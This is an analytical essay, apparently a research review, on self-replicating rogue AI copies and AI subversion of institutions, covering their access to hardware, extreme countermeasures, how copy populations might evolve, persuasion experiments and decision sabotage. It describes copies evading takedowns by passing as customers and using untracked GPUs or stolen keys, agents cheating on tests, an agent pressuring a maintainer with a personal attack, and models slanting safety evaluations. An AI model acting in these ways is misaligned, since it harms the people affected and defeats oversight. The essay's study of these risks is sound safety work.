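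Rogue AIs could still get some GPUs. Wijk pointed out that many GPUs are untracked, and suggested that AI agents could recruit people to buy them from shops or set up fake start-ups, and might install small data centres in ordinary office buildings. Another participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. But Wijk did not expect rogue AIs to control even 5 per cent of all GPUs, and thought their position would get worse over time as companies and governments handled new chips more carefully.

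Even a cooperative cloud company would have trouble recognising a self-replicating copy of a popular open-weight model, because thousands of paying customers run the same model. It couldn't rely on a list of forbidden files either, since changing a single weight changes a file's digital fingerprint. It would have to judge by what the model was doing and who was paying, and customers generally don't want their hosts to inspect their work.

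Small models are much harder to contain. A model with 27 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up less than 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Millions of people own such cards, which no cloud company can switch off. Household devices are even more scattered, but a fleet the size of Kimwolf has only as much computing power as 40 H100s, which is less than a single copy of the very large model would occupy.

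Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the TV-box experiment, telling reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis and that he detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, 2026). His criticism is fair about the scale of the threat, but Anthropic's advice to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", quoted by Cybernews, is about persistence, which weak hardware does not prevent. Together, the estimates suggest that small copies could be nearly impossible to eradicate but would have little computing power, while large copies would be more capable but easier to cut off.

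NDTV reports that Anthropic's researchers also mention replicators that steal access keys. A stolen key lets an agent use a company's model at someone else's expense, so even a tiny program can have the abilities of a frontier model. But the company can cancel the key, which makes this kind of replicator the easiest to stop once somebody notices.

### Extreme measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He considered nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown and defensive AI, but not local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or anything that would take long negotiations.

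A nuclear explosion at high altitude creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one. The effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse's field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded in the same way.

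Damage to power grids and communications would probably be severe, leaving people less able to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer doubts, with good reason, that this option would ever be viable.

The internet has no off switch, but Vermeer describes three ways to disrupt it. The companies that carry most long-distance traffic could stop announcing their routes, but most of them are probably outside the United States. The US government might find it easier to reach the twelve organisations that operate the internet's root name servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. Nine are American and the others are in allied countries. If the root servers were shut down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses.

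Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but it has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some of the rest would take other routes.

Shutting down the internet could do immense harm, because banks, emergency services, armed forces and industrial control systems all depend on it. In the model, a shutdown would reduce b, perhaps to nearly zero, but existing copies would keep running until someone removed them. If there were 10,000 copies and defenders kept removing them at a rate of 0.15 per copy per day, removing them all would take about two months, and the defenders would have to work without the internet. Even then, a saved file could start another outbreak when the internet came back.

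Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, which supports Segerie on eradication. His conclusion is weaker evidence about whether ordinary measures could keep a population small, because he assumes an AI that is deeply integrated with important systems and can function without human maintainers. Such an AI would be far harder to stop than a Qwen model on a stolen server. His study also excludes the local and coordinated measures that defenders have used against botnets. He thinks rapid local and national responses could become possible if governments planned them together before a crisis.

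Governments would first have to identify the threat. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. An attack by ownerless copies could look much like one by a foreign state or a criminal gang. A population that doubled every 14 days would quadruple during a four-week investigation.

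### Defence by other AI systems

Vermeer considers defensive AI more promising than either of the other options, though still highly speculative. One kind he describes, "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, without trying to remove it. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

The best argument for a hunter is that it would have much more computing power. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather hardware from many places without being detected. Defenders could also study captured copies and test methods against them in private. The remaining copies would learn which methods worked only after some of the others had been shut down.

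Vermeer worries that a hunter AI restrained enough to stay under human control might be too restrained to defeat its target. This is a serious problem if the target is a very capable AI. It is less serious against small models on slow devices, because the hunter could be far more capable than they are even if it had to ask permission before acting.

Even a program meant to help can cause trouble if it spreads by itself. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw both worms used. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. A program that hunts a rogue AI would also have to enter computers without their owners' consent, in countries whose governments might regard that as an attack. Digital vermin, which use up the rogue AI's computing power, would be worse for those owners because they would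 use up the owners' as well.

AI can help defenders without spreading. A company can use it to find and fix flaws in its own products, which lowers b, and an internet provider can use it to identify infected homes to quarantine, which raises d. Both can do this on their own systems and with their customers' consent. The cheapest devices would benefit least, because a flaw gets fixed only if the manufacturer still issues updates and the owner installs them.

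## How slowly or quickly such a population could evolve

In the model of copying and removal, all copies were alike and none could improve. If copies learned to avoid takedowns, a shrinking population could start to grow. In the example where each copy made 0.20 new copies a day and defenders removed copies at a rate of 0.22, lowering the removal rate to 0.19 would be enough. Segerie's case for an eventual takeover relies on changes like this adding up, but he didn't say how long that would take. The time depends mostly on which part of the agent changes.

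### Five kinds of adaptation

A copy can adapt most quickly by changing its plan during a task. When a host rejects a payment or a program won't install, the copy reads the error and tries something else, usually within minutes and on the hardware it already has. But when somebody shuts the copy down, it loses anything it learned and didn't save.

A copy can also pass notes and tools to new copies. A note might list the hosts that ask for identification. A tool can save far more work than a note, because it is a program that does a job the model would otherwise have to reason through each time. The small model in Anthropic's study would need at least 28 hours to set up inference on a cheap TV box. If the first copy to succeed saved its commands as a script, the next copy on the same type of box could run it and skip most of the wait. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI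 worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a similar hybrid, in which ordinary code does the routine work and the model handles only the unexpected.

An agent's scaffolding is a tool too, and some agents can already rewrite it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes its own code, tests the variants on programming problems and builds later variants from the successful ones. Its score on SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent while the underlying model stayed the same. An agent can therefore improve considerably with fixed weights, at least when it has a reliable test of its performance.

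Altering the weights takes more resources. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on selected examples. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, so a copy on a decent rented server could probably do the same. Finding good examples and checking that the new weights are better overall are harder, since training a model to do one thing often makes it worse at another.

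The most expensive way for such a population to evolve is through research that yields a better model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes a limited example. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to make the model behave better. In roughly 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 ideas and settled on a training method that used about 2,400 examples. The method brought the early model much closer to the finished one on the ten behaviour problems Anthropic tested. But people chose the problems, supplied the models and computing power, and judged the results. An ownerless population would have to do all of that itself, and would need gains in ability as well as behaviour.

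A copy could avoid most of this work by replacing its model with a newer open-weight one. It would download the new weights, transfer its notes and tools, and shut the old model down. It might need a bigger server, but the company that developed the new model would already have paid for the research.

### Why exact copies do not evolve by themselves

All five kinds of adaptation require the model or its developer to work out what to change. Natural selection happens without this whenever the members of a population differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring survive.

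Computers copy data so accurately that copying produces little variation for selection to act on. Influenza viruses make roughly one copying error per new genome, and the rare helpful errors let the virus adapt. File-transfer software checks for errors and resends damaged pieces, so a population that started from one set of weights could still have identical weights after a thousand generations. If the copies were identical in every other way as well, takedowns would reduce their number without changing their traits.

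The variation would have to come from other sources. Copies might revise their notes, rewrite their scaffolding, fine-tune their weights or compress them differently to fit different machines, and people might launch rival versions. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) points out that a successor can copy the trained weights and inherit changes to code, instructions or working notes without anyone repeating the original training. So once somebody has paid to train a large model, the high cost of training does little to stop its copies from evolving.

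### How long selection takes

Suppose one copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it leave 5 per cent more surviving copies per generation than the others do. The ratio of changed to unchanged copies starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. The changed copies make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, so the number of generations g satisfies

1.05^g = 9,999, or g = ln 9,999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 189.

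A change that needs 189 generations takes about 1.6 years at three days a generation, roughly the fastest pace the larger model in Anthropic's study could reach on TV boxes. It takes 8 days at one hour a generation, roughly the pace of Palisade's agents on rented servers.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | At one hour each | At three days each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 926 | 39 days | 7.6 years |
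| 5% | 189 | 8 days | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 51 | 2 days | 5 months |
| 100% | 14 | 14 hours | 6 weeks |

These times assume that the changed copy doesn't disappear by chance while it is rare, though it most likely would. In a population of steady size, ordinary copies multiply exactly as fast as people remove them. By the formula for extinction, a single copy with a 5 per cent advantage then has a chance of only 1 − 1/1.05, or about 5 per cent, of founding a lasting line. The same change would have to arise about 21 times, on average, before it spread.

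Copies that communicate could spread a useful change much faster. A copy that found a better way to avoid detection could send it to all the others, perhaps within hours. But defenders could use those messages to find the copies, or send the copies false advice.

### What copies could learn from their predecessors

Zhou and Freeman tested inherited notes in their study of household devices. According to Centrum.cz, a model with nine billion weights succeeded in setting up inference 45 per cent of the time at first, and 61 to 84 per cent of the time when each generation passed notes to the next. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa gives the same figures and says that new copies received records of what their predecessors had done. *Anthropic предупреждает* adds that the notes covered both failed and successful strategies, but it reports only the top of the range, 84 per cent, which makes the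 gain look more consistent than it was.

The average number of attempts per working copy falls from 2.2 to between 1.2 and 1.6. If every attempt takes 28 hours, whether or not it succeeds, a copy would take 33 to 46 hours to set up instead of 62. At best, that nearly doubles the speed of this step. A population relying on 5 per cent improvements would need about 13 of them to gain as much, and each would have to spread through the population. The notes can't keep producing gains of that size, because a success rate of 84 per cent has little room to rise. Later notes would have to help with something else, such as finding targets or avoiding detection, neither of which the reported test covered.

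The experiment is better evidence of teaching than of natural selection. Cadotte accepts that the copies inherited and revised their parents' working notes and that performance improved over the generations. But Darwinian evolution also requires that inherited differences affect how many descendants each line leaves, and the experiment did not show this. Teaching could be more dangerous than natural selection because it is faster.

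*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two mathematically. In its model, each member of a population chooses between two actions. In every generation, everyone who takes one action reproduces, and everyone who takes the other leaves no offspring. For rogue copies, the choice might be between two kinds of host, with defenders clearing one kind each round. If the first kind survives 70 per cent of the time, a line of copies grows fastest in the long run by placing 70 per cent of its members there. A line that put all its members there would die out the first time defenders cleared that kind of host.

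Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a population is by the growth it loses. For a line that splits its copies evenly between the two kinds of host, the loss per generation is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08,

so it grows about 8 per cent less each generation than the best-adapted line. Under natural selection alone, the population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if well-adapted members are rare at the start. Inherited learning removes that dependence, because each generation can move closer to the right split. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt fastest of all, provided that their learning is effective enough.

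In the model, more variants always speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. On harder problems, the gain approaches a fixed limit. This should help defenders somewhat, because a population with a hundred times as many variants would adapt much less than a hundred times as fast.

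Self-directed improvement can also go wrong if the agents use a bad test. Lo and Zhao show that when agents judge their variants by the wrong target, more search leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. In a Darwin Gödel Machine experiment meant to stop agents from making up tool output, one variant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up output. Anthropic also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated research runs, according to Digital Trends.

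Rogue copies would have particular trouble measuring improvement. They need to improve at surviving, which takes days or weeks to measure, and each test would lose some copies. They would be tempted to use quicker tests, such as whether a new version installs properly or earns more money, but those are poor predictors of what defenders will do. Natural selection would eventually weed out versions that passed the quick tests but survived poorly, though it works more slowly.

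### What selection would favour

Even quick evolution need not lead towards takeover. Segerie expects selection to favour self-preservation first, and cites a simulation that Joel Lehman and colleagues describe in a 2020 collection of surprises from evolutionary computing. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms that had mutated to replicate faster than their ancestors, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. Without any understanding of the test, organisms soon evolved that stopped replicating when they detected the test environment and replicated quickly outside it.

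Takedowns would put rogue copies under similar pressure. A copy that looked like an ordinary paying customer would last longer and leave more descendants than one that scanned thousands of machines. Cadotte works through a simple case with two kinds of agent, one that makes an unauthorised copy on 1 per cent of its opportunities and one that does so on 51 per cent. The riskier kind starts as a tenth of the population but reproduces twice as fast. After seven generations it makes up 93 per cent of the population, and the average rate of unauthorised copying has risen from 6 to 48 per cent, even though no individual agent has changed.

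A defence can cause such a shift by halving the reproduction of the safer kind while the riskier kind evades it. Without the defence, Cadotte's population of ten makes an average of 4.8 unauthorised copies over eight generations. With it, the average falls to about 4.3 if the room this frees stays empty, but rises to about 22.3 if the riskier kind fills it. The numbers are invented, but the same problem applies to household devices. An internet provider that removes an infection without securing the device leaves the device open to a copy that is harder to catch.

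Selection might also favour small, efficient models over clever ones if rogue copies are short of memory and processing time. The newsletter alexwasburne, written by a theoretical biologist, bases this argument on a rule that the ecologist David Tilman found for species competing over one limited resource. The winner is the species that can keep reproducing when the resource is scarcest.

In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and colleagues saw an extreme version of this. They gave a virus's RNA everything it needed to copy itself in a test tube, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh tubes. After 74 transfers, the molecules had lost more than four-fifths of their length and could no longer infect a cell. A model that can plan a takeover likewise needs more memory and time than one that only spreads. Selection would tend to remove the ability to plan unless it also helped the model make more copies.

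### Hendrycks's argument and its critics

Segerie summed up the long-term danger with the title of a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The paper is mostly about systems that companies and armies deploy on purpose. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, new ones inherit much from old ones, and people use and copy the more successful ones.
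2. Competition makes the selection strong, because a company or army that hands more decisions to AI, with fewer checks, can beat a more cautious rival.
3. Selection of this kind favours selfish traits, such as deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding replacement.
4. The things that restrain selfishness among people and animals, such as kinship and the benefits of cooperation, may not protect humans from AIs that no longer need them.
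5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to act against human interests, and people will gradually lose control.

The argument depends on whether competition favours selfish behaviour when people are doing the selecting. It is easy to accept that AI systems vary and that people copy the successful ones, but this doesn't show that the systems will become selfish. Tools from obsidian blades to telephones have multiplied and changed in the same way, through the people who used them, as alexwasburne notes, and people don't worry about telephones becoming selfish.

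The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt Hendrycks's argument. In *The selfish machine?*, they compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders look ahead and choose the traits they want. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and customers will presumably want the same from AI. A defender of the argument could reply that customers can choose only among traits they can observe. A system that hides its failures may sell as well as one that has none, so the market could favour deception without any customer wanting it.

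Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another in a truly Darwinian way. They agree that such AIs could be a grave danger. Autonomously replicating AIs fit this description, so their objection to Hendrycks does little to weaken Segerie's argument.

In his 2024 reply to Segerie, Ngo called the natural-selection argument "fairly weak" but gave no reasons, referring readers to his comments on Twitter instead. One good reason to doubt the argument is that copies may adapt in faster ways. If they improve mainly by redesigning themselves, their traits will depend largely on their aims. Selection would still remove designs that could not survive, but it would have less influence on other traits. Copies with harmless aims might therefore keep them for a long time, while copies that somebody had given harmful aims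 would not need to evolve to become dangerous.

Biologists have also considered this question. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warn that AI could bring about a new "major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made that phrase well known in the 1990s, using it for changes such as the origin of many-celled life, when units that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. According to Cadotte, the 2026 paper covers systems ranging from AI that humans breed under their own control to populations that evolve autonomously. This range is similar to the distinction between domestic and feral AI. Much of the risk would then depend on whether deployed systems can move from human control to autonomous evolution, which depends as much on human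 oversight as on biology.

### Keeping up with the laboratories

Ngo objected more specifically that, to stay relevant, rogue copies would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power and while people tried to shut them down.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete alone now doubles about every four months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. At the current rate, a population that kept the same weights would fall behind the newest models in task length by a factor of eight in one year and 64 in two, not counting any gains from better notes and scaffolding.

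A population running on household devices could not train a competitive model from scratch. Even if a fleet the size of Kimwolf had 40 real H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it would perform only about 5 × 10^23 calculations a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The fleet would need about 40 years to match that, although better training methods would now produce a stronger model from the same number of calculations.

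The comparison is less hopeless if the copies rent hardware. Doing the same amount of training in a year would take about 1,600 H100s, at around $3,000 an hour in total. In the illustrative example where each copy has 20 cents an hour to spare, about 15,000 copies could cover that by pooling all their spare money. But hosts are most likely to ask questions when so much computing power is rented in one place, and the copies would still be far behind the laboratories.

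Copies could try to hide the training by spreading it over many machines, but machines training one model together have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with 27 billion weights, a full update at two bytes per weight is 54 gigabytes, which would take six hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. If a run had 10,000 steps and the machines exchanged updates after each one, the transfers alone would take almost seven years.

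Better methods can reduce this delay a lot. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a way of training language models in which groups of machines communicated about 500 times less often without losing quality in their tests. At that rate, the transfers would take about five days. Each group would still have to hold the whole model and the extra numbers that training requires, which with standard methods take up about 16 bytes per weight. That is more than 430 gigabytes, enough to fill at least six 80-gigabyte GPUs. Takedowns would also keep removing machines during training. A well-equipped population could therefore train over scattered hardware, but the TV boxes and gaming computers that are hardest to clean up would contribute very little.

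### Replacing the model with a newer one

Rogue copies could not match the laboratories' research, as Ngo said, but they might not need to if they could switch to new open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. At the rate of progress Anthropic reports, the length of tasks that models can do doubles in about that time. A population that always moved to the best open-weight model could therefore do tasks about half as long as the frontier models could, and the gap would stay about the same from year to year.

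However, the best open-weight models are also very large. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, which would require at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two servers with eight H100s each could hold it, at about $30 an hour. Many copies of an agent could share one installation, since it can answer many requests at once, but taking down that installation would stop them all. Copies on weaker hardware would have to use smaller models, which trail the frontier by more than four months.

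An agent that changes its model may still continue the same lineage, because for natural selection a lineage is whatever passes on differences that affect survival, and that doesn't have to be the weights. The forum post *personality self replicators* points out that agents such as OpenClaw are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. The weights in Palisade's experiment were more than two million times larger. A commenter on the post adds that such an agent could switch models almost as easily as it changes its prompts, though it probably couldn't do much useful fine-tuning while it relied on frontier models.

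There is some evidence that an agent's character can survive a move to a different model. In *persona self replication experiment*, an AI persona directed its own copying onto GPT-4o and, a little less faithfully, onto a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The persona's own specifications of what to preserve worked better than a selection guided by the researchers. The persona had a smarter model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a helper and access to fine-tuning services. The researchers provided both, so the experiment did not show that a persona can survive by itself.

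If the notes, tools and aims carry over and still affect how well the agent survives, it is reasonable to call the result the same lineage. But switching models discards any effects of selection or fine-tuning on the old weights. The new model comes with its own developer's training and may refuse to continue. The larger Qwen model, for example, refused in 62 per cent of Palisade's runs. This is a problem for Segerie's argument, which depends on copies becoming more capable while selection shapes their goals. If the capability comes from new weights, the goals can carry over only in a small collection of text files, which the new model might not follow.

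The old model might also see a reason not to switch to a new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined an abstract version of this problem in 2013. According to Cadotte's summary, a formal system can have difficulty establishing that an equally strong successor is trustworthy. A copy that cared about its aims could face the same difficulty, and might prefer to stay as it was and fall behind. Copies that switched anyway would have an advantage, but they would also be the least careful to preserve their aims.

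How far a population could fall behind the newest models and still succeed depends on what it would have to do. A permanent lag of four months would be a serious handicap in a takeover, because the population would have to defeat companies and governments with newer models and far more hardware. It could persist just by staying ahead of the people who clean up neglected devices, many of whom are slow. The Conficker worm survived for years after its creators abandoned it. But a population that relied on new open-weight models for all its progress would be stuck with the last one it had downloaded if companies stopped releasing them, unless it could steal a newer one.

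## What it means for AI to subvert an institution, and how far it can

An escaped copy of a model has to find computers, pay for them and hide, whereas a model used by a ministry or an AI company gets its computers, passwords and upgrades from the people who deploy it. Ngo's rival worry is what deployed models could do with the access they already have.

Institutional subversion means turning an institution away from its legitimate purposes. AI systems could do this by manipulating people, infiltrating the organisation or abusing authority that people gave them. A foolish policy doesn't by itself count as subversion, because ministries also adopt foolish policies without AI involvement. Great influence doesn't count either if the people in charge understand it and can take it back.

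### Testing the definition

Suppose a finance minister has an AI adviser that never misleads her, and its advice turns out so well that she always takes it. The AI has enormous influence but hasn't subverted anything, because she knows where the advice comes from, it serves the ministry's purposes, and she can ignore it at any time. Her habit of taking the advice is still dangerous, because if a later version were dishonest, she would probably go on trusting it, and by then nobody in the ministry might be able to check its work.

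Flattery is harder to classify because models can flatter without promoting any particular policy. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it praised users too readily. Suppose a model tells a minister that his half-formed plan is brilliant, and he goes ahead with it. If the model would have praised any plan, it has made the government worse at its job but hasn't steered it toward a particular policy. Praising only the policies it favours would be steering, and therefore subversion, even if the minister welcomed the praise. Officials could look for the difference by showing the model the opposite plan and seeing whether it praises that plan as much.

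Suppose a laboratory asks a model to test its successor, and the model records dangerous answers as safe so that the successor passes. This is subversion, because the laboratory ran the test to find such answers. But an unintended bias could produce the same wrong marks. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tend to favour their own writing when they grade texts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines sabotage to include tampering with safety research, whether the model does it inadvertently or in pursuit of a dangerous goal. That breadth is sensible for prevention, since either could let a dangerous model through. Intent still matters, because a model with an aim may change its method when somebody starts checking, while an accidental bias stays the same.

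### Disempowerment without a plot, and coups by people

People could also lose control of their institutions without any AI system misbehaving. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

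If AI does most of the work, money stops flowing to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their money to lobby against any remedy. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might get richer for a while as they lose their influence. All of this could happen with every AI system doing what its owner asked, so making each one obedient would not prevent it. In institutional subversion, by contrast, some system abuses somebody's trust, and an investigator could in principle find out which one.

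*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a different danger, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize power. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. An executive at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then deploy. Or a few officials might have sole access to superhuman planning, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. In these cases humans subvert the institution, using AI as a tool. This overlaps with subversion by AI when a model conceals whom it serves, because the model is then infiltrating the institution on their behalf.

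Both neighbouring dangers involve losing the safeguard that rulers need other people's cooperation. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers would offer that protection only if they too refused unlawful orders.

### How much authority AI holds now

The best figures come from Anthropic, an AI laboratory, which reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code going into its codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. People still decide which problems matter and which results to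 trust, so "led" doesn't mean that Claude set the company's priorities.

Human supervision is probably getting thinner, though. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent the same total time reviewing it would spend an eighth as long on each line. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's public service. The reviewer is useful, but the same family of models now writes most of the code and checks it.

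Governments seem to delegate much less. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that a typical major government makes more limited use of its models than the company does, and that legislatures and similar bodies adopt new technology cautiously. It also acknowledged that it can see little of how governments use them. Formal authority is a poor guide to influence, however. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asks AI tools for a second opinion, which gives models a way to influence a head of government without any official role.

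The Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in June and July 2025. American military policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a person can approve a target without judging it. In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed this, describing the tool as a database that analysts consult. If Abraham's sources are right, the system was making most of the decision, though a person formally held the authority. Lavender isn't a language model, and nobody has suggested that it had aims of its own.

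### Persuading decision-makers

The simplest way for an AI to influence an institution is to change its leaders' minds, and there is now good evidence that models are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

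People who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further towards the proposal than the control group did. The table gives the results for the human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
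| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

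The AI seems to have won mainly by volume. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

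In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21 pence more per person than the control conversation, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. So the AI's advantage isn't limited to changing opinions, though the stakes were low.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would help an institution that decides slowly, but would be little help to a minister who signs a contract the same afternoon after being persuaded.

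None of this amounts to capturing an institution. The people in the experiments were survey participants talking to a stranger, with no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake if they were wrong. Officials have lawyers, rivals and budgets to consider, and usually have to convince other officials. Among people who started out opposed, 48 per cent supported the proposal after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. If those rates held for officials, an AI that separately lobbied five committee members who all opposed a plan would win a majority 46 per cent of the time, while a human who converted 30 per cent of opponents would do so 16 per cent of the time. If three such committees had to agree, the AI's chance would drop to 10 per cent and the human's to 0.4 per cent.

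Dividing the decision among several people therefore protects against both human and AI persuaders, but it protects better against humans. Real committee members also argue among themselves and hear from the other side, which may have an AI too. In every experiment, researchers told the model what to argue for. To capture an institution, an AI would need an aim, either its own or somebody else's, and would have to pursue it through many conversations.

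In a few cases, agents have made crude attempts to pressure a single person who stood in their way. In one UK test, an agent used fake identities to press a human for approval. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used graphics library. When the volunteer who maintained the library turned it down, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

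### Controlling the information they rely on

A model that writes a minister's briefings may be able to influence her decisions without arguing with her. Anthropic uses the term "decision sabotage" for a model shaping the information that reaches important officials in order to push government actions in a direction it prefers. Without writing anything false, the model might leave an objection out of one briefing and put a favourable study at the top of the next.

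No AI system is known to have deliberately subverted a government. The best evidence that an institution can act on bad information for years comes from ordinary software with no goals of its own. Horizon, the accounting system at Britain's Post Office, showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 branch operators of theft, fraud or false accounting. Police, prosecutors and auditors missed the error. The courts, a separate part of the state, should have caught it, but the law let them presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office controlled most of the evidence.

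Deliberate sabotage of this kind would have to go on for a long time, since one slanted briefing rarely settles a policy. If each slanted briefing has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the model, a model that slants 300 of them has only a 5 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Anthropic relies mostly on the need for such prolonged sabotage. It found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had consistent aims that would make it slant so many decisions, and it considered its ability to monitor government use only a weak protection.

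Officials also get information from newspapers, foreign allies, opposition politicians and angry letters. Campaigners, journalists and the branch operators who sued did much to expose Horizon. These sources help less if the people providing the information use the same model.

### Abusing delegated authority

An agent with permission to edit files, send messages or move money can act without persuading anybody. Lynch and colleagues tested this in a simulated AI laboratory, where the agent worked on a safety project. The project team planned to remove some of a model's capacity to describe its own internal states. In the backstory, the agent had objected and the project lead had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models.

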